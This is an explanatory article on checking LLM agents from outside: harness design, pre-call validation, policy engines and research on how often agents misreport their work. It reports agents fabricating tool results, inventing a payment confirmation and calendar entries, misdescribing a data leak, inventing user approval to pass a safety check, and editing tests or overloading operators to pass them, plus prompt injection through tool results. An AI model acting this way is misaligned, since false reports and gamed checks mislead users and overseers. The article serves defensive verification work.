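# Checking LLM agents from outside: validating tool calls, outputs and claims without relying on the agent's own report

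## Agents, tool calls and the places where a check can sit

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary functions that, for example, look up an invoice, charge a card or send an email. The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the loop and passes messages between the model and the tools. One part of the harness, the executor, carries out or refuses each tool call. At the end, the model writes a message to the user, which usually contains a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did and what it checked.

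An agent's report on its own work comes from the same model that did the work, and it can be wrong about both the facts and the actions taken. External checking uses software and records that the agent does not control to determine whether the work succeeded. The parts are mostly familiar, such as type checks, database queries and protected logs. Deciding where to put them and being clear about what each one proves is harder.

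In the example used throughout, an agent must charge a customer $120.00 for invoice 4417, which has lines of $40.00, $55.00 and $25.00. It must then email the customer a receipt and report back.

### One run, step by step

The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that a call may contain. In OpenAI's coding agent, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the prompt then becomes a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), the model generates more tokens, and software turns those back into text. That text is either a final response or a request for a tool call.

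Suppose the model has already looked up the invoice. It now generates a call with the three fields that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists, an identifier, a tool name and an input:

```json
{"id": "call_02", "name": "charge_customer",
 "input": {"invoice": 4417, "amount": "120.00", "currency": "USD"}}
```

At this point no card has been charged. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness has to parse the text, find the function named `charge_customer`, and pass it to the executor. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour. The arguments arrive as JSON, a plain-text format for named fields, and the application's own code decodes them and runs the function.

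The executor calls the payment service, which returns a status of "succeeded", a charge number and an amount. The harness labels this result with the identifier `call_02`, adds it to the prompt and queries the model again. The model generates an email call, the harness repeats the process, and eventually the model produces a message with no tool call. The harness can log every call, argument and result in a record called the trace.

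### The final answer is more generated text

In Bolin's account, the harness uses the final message only as a signal that the turn is over. A message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" ends the loop because no tool call comes with it. The basic loop has no step that compares the message with the tool results.

Suppose the invoice agent ends with the message "I charged $120.00 for invoice 4417, verified the charge and emailed the receipt." At least two runs could produce this message. In one, the model called a lookup tool after the charge, and the payment service returned a matching record. In the other, the model made no such call and wrote "verified" because it is a likely word in a message of that kind. A user who has only the message can't tell which run occurred, but a user who has the trace can check it for the lookup call.

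Researchers who label agent runs already look for evidence beyond the agent's own statements. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a verification only if the agent obtained outside evidence after it had something to verify, for example by running a test, querying the service or inspecting the file. Statements such as "looks correct" don't count, and neither does a call that declares the task complete. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, has a separate category for runs whose final message says that tests pass when the record contains no passing test run. How often agents make such unsupported claims varies widely with the model and the setting.

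Bolin explains that when a long run pushes the conversation past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the earlier conversation. The model may then write its report without the exact text of the charge result in its context.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested self-review as a fix for this, using a made-up vendor-onboarding task with six obligations. In both conditions, the same model wrote the same plan and went through the same self-review, and one of the six completion claims lacked its required evidence. The agent closed the task in all three runs when the decision was its own, but the task stayed open in all three when an outside layer compared the evidence against a written definition of done. The experiment used one small model on a task Salas designed, and the layer did what Salas had programmed it to do, so the results prove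 little about how often agents close tasks without the required evidence. In this experiment, self-review produced a complete plan but did not establish whether the work had happened.

### Three tests for an external check

A check is external if the agent cannot write or alter its code, its evidence or its verdict. All three conditions have to hold.

A check's code includes everything that determines what the check does, including thresholds, configuration files and the prompt of a reviewing model. The evidence is whatever the check reads. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) bases its whole evaluation on evidence from channels that the agents under test can neither manipulate nor anticipate, and ignores their self-reports. The verdict is the check's result and the path it takes to whoever acts on it. If a check returns "failed" to the agent and relies on the agent to tell the user, the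 user still reads something the agent wrote. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, makes a related distinction between a separate verifier, which may only advise, and a structural gate, which stops the work until it passes.

There is also a security argument for outside checks. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or tool result that the model reads. If the safety check is also text in the model's context, one successful injection both defeats the check and triggers the harmful action. They therefore want an outside monitor that the agent cannot bypass. In practice, a safeguard may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the built-in shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

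The ideas behind these checks are decades older than language models. Accountants and banks have long practised separation of duties, which the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* describes as ensuring that "no single person" can carry out steps that would produce an undetected fraud. For example, the clerk who enters new stock does not also check stock out. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson made this a basis for computer security, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the parts of their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. Database constraints work similarly, since the database engine rejects a negative amount or a duplicate invoice number whatever the application sends. Programmers have a related method called design by contract. The tutorial for the language Eiffel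 defines a precondition as what a caller must satisfy before requesting a service, and a postcondition as what the service must then deliver.

### Four hard cases

**A second model reading the same context** usually lacks independent evidence, because much of what it reads is the first model's prose. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave five judge models the records of customer-service agents and asked whether each task had been completed. The best configuration reached an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Judges rated records with confident completion language 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, whether or not the task had been completed. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 even when shown only the user requests and tool outputs. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the models of late 2026, so newer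 judges may do better.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four ways a reviewer can be independent: it has not seen the conversation, it has not reviewed the work before, it is not subordinate to the author, or it is a different model. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. The same model did not do significantly better in a fresh session than in the original one. A fresh same-model review combined with a review by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two same-model reviews found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from having a stronger reviewer.

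Agreement between models can also be misleading. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, found that a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even in a fresh context that didn't show where the answer came from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A second model can pass the three tests if the harness fixes its instructions, gives it the payment service's own records and acts directly on its verdict. It is then an external check, but it will still make some errors. Comparing two numbers is a better way to check the amount of a charge, and it takes less compute.

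**A test file that the agent may edit** fails as a check on code. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero but also hurt performance on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the edits. Some agents still passed by special-casing the test inputs or by overloading operators (redefining what a comparison such as "equals" does). An agent that overloads operators has in effect written part of the check, because the protected file runs the agent's definition of equality. With special-casing, the check is external but too narrow.

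**A log that the agent writes** is its self-report in another format. Agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal-app tasks, write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish. Advani correctly treats that field as the agent's claim and compares it with separate tests of what changed in the apps. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) separates the log from the agent by keeping the log store and the signing key out of reach of the tools the agent can call.

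A log written by the harness doesn't rely on the agent's own report, but the harness can still be wrong. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. They noticed only because their sandbox kept a second record of the same messages. Receipts, which are protected records of single tool results, partly address the problem of trusting logs.

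**A database query that the harness runs** gives the clearest pass, provided that the agent cannot write the row being queried. If the agent has a tool that sets an invoice to "paid", that flag does not show that the payment went through, and the harness should query the payment service instead. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer-service agents this way, by comparing the final state of the database with a goal state. The query can still miss failures that it doesn't cover. On some τ-bench tasks the correct outcome is to change nothing, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks. Likewise, if a single charge of $120.00 was due, a query for "any charge on invoice 4417" would also pass a charge of $1,200.00 or two charges of $120.00.

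### Where a check can sit

The loop offers four points at which the harness can stop and test something.

| Point | What the check can read | Errors it can catch in the invoice run | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | The proposed call and the stored invoice | A missing field, the wrong customer, $1,200.00 in place of $120.00 | Whether the service will do what the call requests |
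| After the result | The tool's response | An error code, an empty reply, a response about another invoice | Whether the response matches what happened |
| After the effect | The payment service's own records | A "succeeded" with no charge behind it, a second charge | Whether the agent will report it correctly |
| Before the answer goes out | The draft answer and the trace | "Emailed the receipt" with no email call, $102.00 for $120.00 | Whether the results in the trace were true |

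Only a check at the first point can prevent a harmful action. Checks at later points detect it after it has happened, and somebody then has to issue a refund. Some errors need no check if the tool makes them impossible. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, so a charge tool could take its amount from the stored invoice.

The first point is not always available, because Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually sees the request only after the tool has finished. A check at the third point can run too early, because a charge may take effect after the harness has stopped waiting (a late commit). One query that finds no charge therefore doesn't make it safe to charge again. Idempotency keys, identifiers that let the service recognise a repeated request, exist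 largely for this case.

A single check at the end, however thorough, is not enough, because a correct final state can coexist with harmful steps along the way (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). For example, an agent that charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge leaves the right balance but still inconveniences the customer. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on τ-bench in which 27 to 78% of reported successes contained procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check. SE-ML's practice guide *Verification-First Engineering* recommends running the least demanding check that could expose an error right after each step.

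### Well formed, supported, true

People use "verified" to mean three different things. An answer is well formed if it has the right fields and types and its parts are consistent, for instance if the three lines add up to the total. It is supported, or grounded, if the trace contains results that back it. It is true if it describes the world correctly.

Whether an agent's answer is well formed, whether the trace supports it and whether it is true are separate questions. An answer with a charge number that the model made up can be well formed but unsupported. If the payment tool points at a test account by mistake, it returns "succeeded" but no money moves, so the claim "I charged $120.00" is supported but false. If the payment service emails receipts automatically and the agent never called the email tool, "the customer has a receipt" may be true even though nothing in the trace supports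 it.

Agents also tend to claim more than their evidence supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran an initialization test with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt, because the test had shown only that initialization worked with the mock client.

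Sometimes the records can't show whether an agent's claim is true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. If the harness crashed before it stored the result of the email call, "I emailed the receipt" is undecidable on the trace alone, and the check should report which record is missing instead of passing or failing the claim.

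## How often agents report things that did not happen

Published rates of false self-reports run from zero to more than 60%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers counted. The lowest figures for current models come from developers who screened large numbers of training runs for clear contradictions. The highest come from experiments in which researchers broke a tool or chose tasks on which an honest agent would have to admit failure. Researchers often call a false self-report a fabrication, regardless of intent, when the agent asserts a result or an action that no tool result supports, or states a wrong value as fact.

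### Wrong answers built on damaged data

Ordinary tool failures include servers that time out, files that won't open and queries that return half their rows. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, caused such failures on purpose and graded what the agents then told the user. They gave four agents 30 tasks in a sandbox (a sealed-off working environment) with real files, real databases and a small local web server. Every task had a known answer and a second route to it, so an agent could still complete the task if one tool failed.

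In each faulted run, the agent encountered one of nine faults at a chosen tool call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on about half of retries. The other six faults, including a refused permission and a truncated result, recurred on every retry. Running each workable combination of task and fault three times gave 2,100 faulted runs. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known one and labeled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. An honest failure meant that the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result. Another judge model assigned the same label in 94% of sampled cases.

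| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

The last column is derived from the others and matters most to someone reading an agent's final message. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of its failures looked like successes.

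The fabrication rate also depended on the kind of fault. When a tool returned partial data that looked complete, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system refused permission, 15.3% ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported the "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. The same could happen with invoice 4417 if the lookup returned only the $40.00 and $55.00 lines and no error. An agent that added them up would charge $95.00 and report the job as finished.

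The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the tool's output contained nothing the fault could degrade. Kaynar and colleagues' main claim, that the fault matters more than the model, rests on small effects. The type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so most of the variance comes from other things, such as the task.

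### Why partial data does the most harm

Kaynar and colleagues think that the agent accepts the damaged data the first time it sees it, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem, and then bases its answer on that data. They call this silent ingestion. An alternative explanation is that the model invents something after the call fails repeatedly, as errors accumulate in the context and the 20-step limit approaches.

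The best evidence for silent ingestion is an experiment that changed only the content of the faulty reply, keeping the tool, the point of failure and the persistence of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply held misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and in 16.0% when it stated that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero when the reply stated that the data was unavailable. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fell only from 37% to 33%. Silent ingestion can't fully explain that model's fabrications, because it often made up an answer even when the reply stated that there was no data.

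The retry counts also support this, but less strongly than they first appear to. When the fault never cleared, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it once or not at all. But a truncated reply never visibly fails, so the partial-data runs almost automatically fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When the service refused permission or a login, which is a visible failure, agents fabricated in 11 to 15% of runs however often they retried.

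Kaynar and colleagues therefore also counted how often the agent repeated the damaged call. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is consistent with the agent not noticing the damage. Only 55 runs repeated the call more than once, too few to show whether repeating it helps.

Two further tests changed the agent instead of the fault. The first removed the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% before, 45.5% after), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. On partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. Since the share of correct answers held steady overall, the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. Written reasoning seems to have helped agents notice that something was wrong, though it did not help them get the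 answer.

The researchers also tried a short instruction telling the agent to report unavailable data and never to state a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% on refused permissions, with almost no drop in correct answers. On partial data, however, it rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that has not noticed the missing rows would not know that the instruction applies.

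### Results from tools that never ran

A truncated reply at least gives the agent something to misread. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted runs in which the agent reported a tool's result although no tool had run at all. Thirteen agents worked with simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather and booking appointments. A run counted as fabricated if the agent had received no tool output and its final answer still asserted a result or an action that depended on one. The rates ranged from 0 to 42.5%. A selection shows how they vary with the share of runs in which the agent called a tool:

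| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by Gurram's rule | Fabricated, by a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |

Much of this came from the harness. It prompted models to use a simple text format, with an action line for each tool call and a final-answer line at the end. But it set no stop sequence (a string at which generation halts), so a model could keep writing after the action line. The parser also checked for a final answer first. When a model wrote both an action and a final answer in one response, the parser took the answer and ended the run without executing the action.

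In the invoice task, such a completion would contain a well-formed call to charge $120.00, followed immediately by "I charged $120.00 for invoice 4417", but the payment service would never receive the call.

The nine proprietary models in the study produced 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote the action and the final answer in a single completion. The judge model classified 272 of the 469 as fabrications, according to the sum of Gurram's per-model counts. A stop sequence after the action line, or a parser that rejects any completion containing both lines, would probably have prevented most of these. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% under native function calling, where the model's interface returns each call as structured data, separate from the prose.

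The harness explains only part of this. Under the same parser, GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs, while Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in 10 of 200. A model that writes a call's result before the call has run is fabricating, and the faulty parser passes the result to the user.

Gurram took these counts from runs made for a separate experiment, in which the software had planted a wrong argument in the first tool call. The wrong argument can't have caused the fabrications, because they occurred in runs without a tool call, where the software had nothing to alter. Simulated tools don't seem to be the cause either, since in a pilot with four OpenAI models and 80 tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The rule-based rates are lower bounds because the rule missed about three in ten of the cases the judge model flagged. No human has labelled the runs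 yet.

Most of these models are old. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-2.0-Flash are several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But developers can still introduce the parser fault into any loop that reads actions and answers from free text.

### Actions that no record shows

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea came across false reports while testing whether three agents would expose private data during 12 routine tasks (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). One task was to book a flight in a web browser, pay for it and enter the trip in a calendar.

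The agent reached the payment page and clicked the Pay button. The tool's reply included an instruction to take a snapshot of the page. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a dialog confirming the payment. No tool output contained such a dialog, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form with its Pay button. The agent clicked another element, waited again without taking a snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and a "confirmed" status, none of which had appeared in any tool output, and told the user that the booking was complete.

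The calendar events make this worse than a false chat message, because anyone who later checked the calendar would find two entries, both written by the agent, that seemed to confirm the booking.

In another task, an agent told a new employee by email that the staff handbook was attached, but its call to the email tool included no attachment. A judge model caught this by reading the call's arguments. A third agent sent a customer the internal risk flags on the customer's account, then recorded that it had explained the matter "without revealing internal risk flags". A check that looks only for missing actions would not catch this, because the agent did act but described the action wrongly.

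Newer models still produce such cases, though rarely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a public account of the company's pre-release tests, describes two. In the first, which came from use by Anthropic's own staff, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. The model passed the check by inventing a quotation from the user, which was possible because the model could write the evidence that the check read. In the second, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic puts the group of behaviours that includes the invented approval at under 0.01% of monitored completions, and the group that includes the invented praise at under 0.001%.

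### Rates for frontier models in autumn 2026

Anthropic used an automated classifier to flag reinforcement-learning episodes, the practice tasks on which a model trains, in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of training environments, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. Other recent Claude models fell between 0.16% and 0.30%. The true rates are presumably higher because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases, and the rates may differ on customers' tasks.

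Rates of false reporting can be far higher when the agent's work contains failures. The vendor blog Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card of June 2026, gives results for a test in which a model has to summarise a coding session with failing tests and unimplemented features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, about 140 times its rate in training episodes. Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 3.7%. The most likely reason for the gap between Sonnet 4.6's two rates is that every session in the summary test contains failures the model could misreport, while many training episodes contain none, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

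OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One evaluation uses coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit dishonesty. It counts misleading statements in the final response about completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about four times that of GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, where the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

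OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models, using simulated tools, while a monitor flagged misaligned behaviour. GPT-6 Astra received low-severity flags on 13.62% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.46%. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as one example of low-severity behaviour, but the flags also cover other conduct, so false reports account for only part of the 13.62%.

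All these improvements may be overstated, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 50.6% of samples that it was being evaluated. Partly for that reason, Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

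Even so, all of these comparisons show large differences in the same direction. Frontier models of autumn 2026 very likely misreport their work much less often than those of early 2026. How much this helps depends on the number of runs. If Mythos 5.1's 0.18% rate carried over to invoices, a company with 10,000 runs a day would receive 18 false reports a day that read like the accurate ones.

### Can the model check its own work?

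With rates falling this fast, the model might be able to check itself. Self-checking needs no extra software, and a model can judge things that are hard to put into code, such as whether a reply looks incomplete. The chain-of-thought experiment is fairly direct evidence that such checking reduces fabrication. Agents can also fix some problems once they see them. In a variation on their main experiment, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change a file's permissions after the operating system had refused access. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from zero to 4.2%, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

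Two early self-correction methods from 2023, Reflexion and Self-Refine, had a model reflect on its previous output and try again, on the assumption that reflection would improve the result. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, is the best-known reply and is cited by Kaynar and colleagues. It showed that self-correction without outside information often made the output worse. That finding concerns models that are now long out of date, so it may not hold for current ones.

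Newer results are mixed. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents under several kinds of stress at once and found an agent with Reflexion less robust than one with a plain loop. Gurram found that when a call contained a planted wrong argument, agents rarely recovered by noticing the odd result and repeating the call correctly. In the coding-summary test, however, newer models are much more likely to admit a failure they can see. Every session in that test has failed, so the drop from 65.2% to 4.6% can't come from newer models failing less.

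Much of the disagreement depends on whether the error leaves any sign in the model's context. A second look can find an error that produced a failing test or an error message, but a truncated reply leaves no such sign. If the lookup returns only two of the three lines of invoice 4417, the model can add them correctly to get $95.00, and rechecking the sum won't reveal the missing line. Finding the mistake requires a comparison with something outside that reply, such as the stored total of $120.00 or a count of the invoice's lines.

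A capable agent can fetch that evidence with another tool call, and a good one often will. But the agent then decides whether to check, and the user learns the outcome from the agent's own message. In the flight-booking run, the tool's reply included an explicit instruction to check, and the agent skipped the step twice. A harness can make the same query after every run, whether or not the agent does.

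## Checking a tool call before it runs

After the model writes its request to charge $120.00 for invoice 4417, no money has moved and the executor can still reject the request. The executor can check it in seven steps, stopping at the first failure. In the version below, the request also names the customer, C-2081.

| Check | What the executor reads | A request it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The task permits the tool | The list of tools for this task | A refund |
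| The arguments fit the schema | The tool's schema | An amount of "about 120" |
| The identifiers exist and belong together | Invoice and customer records | Invoice 4417 with another customer's number |
| The values match a trusted source | The stored invoice total | $1,200.00 |
| Business rules and preconditions hold | The invoice's status, spending limits | A charge on a paid invoice |
| The approval covers these exact arguments | The stored approval | $120.00 when the manager approved $95.00 |
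| Nothing has changed since the earlier checks | The invoice record again | $120.00 after a colleague has removed the $25.00 line |

The order of the checks matters in two places. The permission check must run before any lookup, because a detailed error about invoice 4417 would reveal to an unauthorised caller that the invoice exists. The check for changes must run immediately before execution.

### Permission and form

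Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. MCP's current specification, *Tools* (2026), requires every tool server to validate all inputs and control access.

A server may list fewer tools for a caller whose credentials allow less, so an agent that only answers questions about invoices can be given a list without the charge tool. The executor still has to check each call, because a model can write the name of a tool that isn't on its list. Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, such as `search`, so a permission should specify both the server and the tool. Clients must treat a server's annotations about how a tool behaves as untrusted unless the server is trusted,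 so that a tool isn't exempted from a check just because its maker labelled it harmless.

A schema for the charge tool might look like this:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "invoice":  {"type": "integer"},
   "customer": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{4}$"},
   "amount":   {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]+\\.[0-9]{2}$"},
   "currency": {"enum": ["USD"]}},
 "required": ["invoice", "customer", "amount", "currency"],
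 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The amount is text with exactly two decimals because many programs store decimal fractions inexactly. The last line makes the executor refuse any field that the schema doesn't list, such as a misspelled optional field that the tool would otherwise ignore. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model to tokens that fit the schema, prevents many of these errors as the model writes. But this schema accepts both "120.00" and "1200.00". A maximum of $500.00 would exclude the larger amount, along with every genuine invoice above $500.00.

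### Matching values to a trusted source

The executor next looks up invoice 4417 and confirms that it belongs to customer C-2081. The MCP specification describes a handle, an identifier that a server issues for use in later calls, as "a name, not a capability". An authenticated server should check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. Likewise, knowing the number 4417 doesn't give anyone the right to charge the invoice.

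The check should compare the amount with a source that the model can't alter, here the total in the invoice database. Finding the figure somewhere in the trace isn't enough. If a customer writes in an email that the total is $1,200.00 and the model copies the figure, the amount matches a tool result, the email, but customers don't set the price. The developer therefore has to set provenance rules, which specify which source may supply each argument. For example, the amount and currency might have to come from the invoice database, and the email address from the customer record.

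Some arguments can't be checked against such a record. An agent might have to pay into an account whose number it finds on a supplier's web page, and the same page might contain planted instructions. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) limits what can pass from such a page into later calls. A separate worker agent handles each tool call in its own context and reads the raw output, and only values that fit a schema go back to the main agent. This isolation alone held the success rate of attacks to 2.19%. With two further safeguards, the rate was 0.78% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails and web pages. Agents with all these protections also completed slightly more of the benchmark's ordinary tasks than undefended agents (64.36% against 63.54%).

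Isolation works partly because planted text otherwise stays in the context and influences every later decision. In undefended runs of four steps, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the text arrived in the first step and 15.38% when it arrived in the second. But a schema blocks planted instructions much better than wrong numbers. A false total of $1,200.00 would fit the schema and pass from the worker to the main agent, so the executor would still have to compare it with the stored invoice.

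### The damage from one wrong argument

Gurram measured how much harm a well-formed wrong argument does. Each agent attempted the same task twice. In one run, software replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong value that still fit the schema, such as Manchester for London, another patient's number or a date 180 days off. The tool ran with the altered argument and the agent received the result. A program then worked out from the user's request which calls and values were correct, and graded both runs.

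Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the altered argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. These figures include many runs, among them nearly all of Gemini-2.0-Flash's, in which the agent never executed a call, so there was nothing to corrupt. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Because these pairs were selected by what happened in the altered run, the 44.7-point increase isn't a clean causal estimate.

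In 286 pairs a correct result became a wrong one, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 152 of those 157, the agent had originally used the correct argument but received the result of a different request and continued.

Reviewing the answers afterwards would have caught little of this. When three judge models graded the same pairs by majority vote, the measured effect fell from 22.0 points to 2.5. A simple text match found fewer errors after the alteration than before it, because an answer about the wrong city still contained many of the expected words. The judges could compare each answer only with a description of its task, but reviewers often have nothing more.

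Because Gurram planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often models write a wrong argument themselves. These older models also worked without the parameter schemas, so current agents would probably start from a much lower error rate. The harm from running a wrong call is more likely to apply to current agents, since an agent that receives a plausible result has little reason to doubt it. Gurram's program compared the executed arguments with the correct ones after the run. An executor can make the same comparison before running the call if it has a trusted record to compare against.

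### Business rules and policy engines

A charge for the right amount can still be wrong to make because the invoice is in dispute or already paid, the sum needs a manager's consent, or the request lacks an idempotency key. These preconditions come from the business and can change when the tool doesn't, so it helps to keep them as separate rules for a policy engine. This is a program that applies the rules to a description of a proposed call and returns a verdict such as allow, deny or ask a person.

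*AgentSpec* (2025) gives each rule three parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to test and an action to enforce. In simplified form, a rule for the invoice agent might be:

```
trigger:  charge_customer
check:    amount > 500.00
enforce:  ask a manager
```

AgentSpec can also use self-examination by the agent as the enforced action. That would return the decision to the model, so the check would no longer be external.

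*Progent* (2025) wraps each tool and checks every call against rules that allow or forbid it based on the tool's name and arguments. Some rules are general, and a model can write others for the user's request. During the run, a model can also decide whether to change the rules after seeing a tool's result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies these updates as a weak point, because instructions planted in a result may lead the model to loosen the rules. *ActGov* (2026) explains that Progent uses a solver to determine whether an update narrows or widens the set of permitted calls. A harness could apply narrowing updates automatically and send widening ones to a person.

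Rules that check one call at a time can miss harm caused by a sequence of calls. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses rules written in a logic language, which derive a verdict from facts about the tools, the task and the earlier calls. One case combines a database tool with a tool that updates projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Each is acceptable alone, but the rules deny a GitHub update that follows a database query, because the update could carry private records to an outside service.

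The logic rules, ordinary program code and a language model given the full written policy each gave the right verdict on all 20 test scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect scores show only that all three implementations matched the specification. Removing rules showed that having the necessary rules mattered more than which engine applied them. Without the rules on combinations, the program code still judged all 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step workflows. The language model, given the same facts but no explicit rules, got 15 of 20 right.

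All these engines need facts as input, and ordinary code can't supply every fact. For example, working out whether an amount came from the user or from a stranger's email can require understanding a long conversation. ActGov, which Zhang and colleagues built, uses a language model only for such facts. Before each call, ActGov fills in a fixed form. Code supplies entries such as the tool's name and whether an approval is still outstanding. The model supplies only the entries that require reading, choosing each value from a short list. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call based on the completed form.

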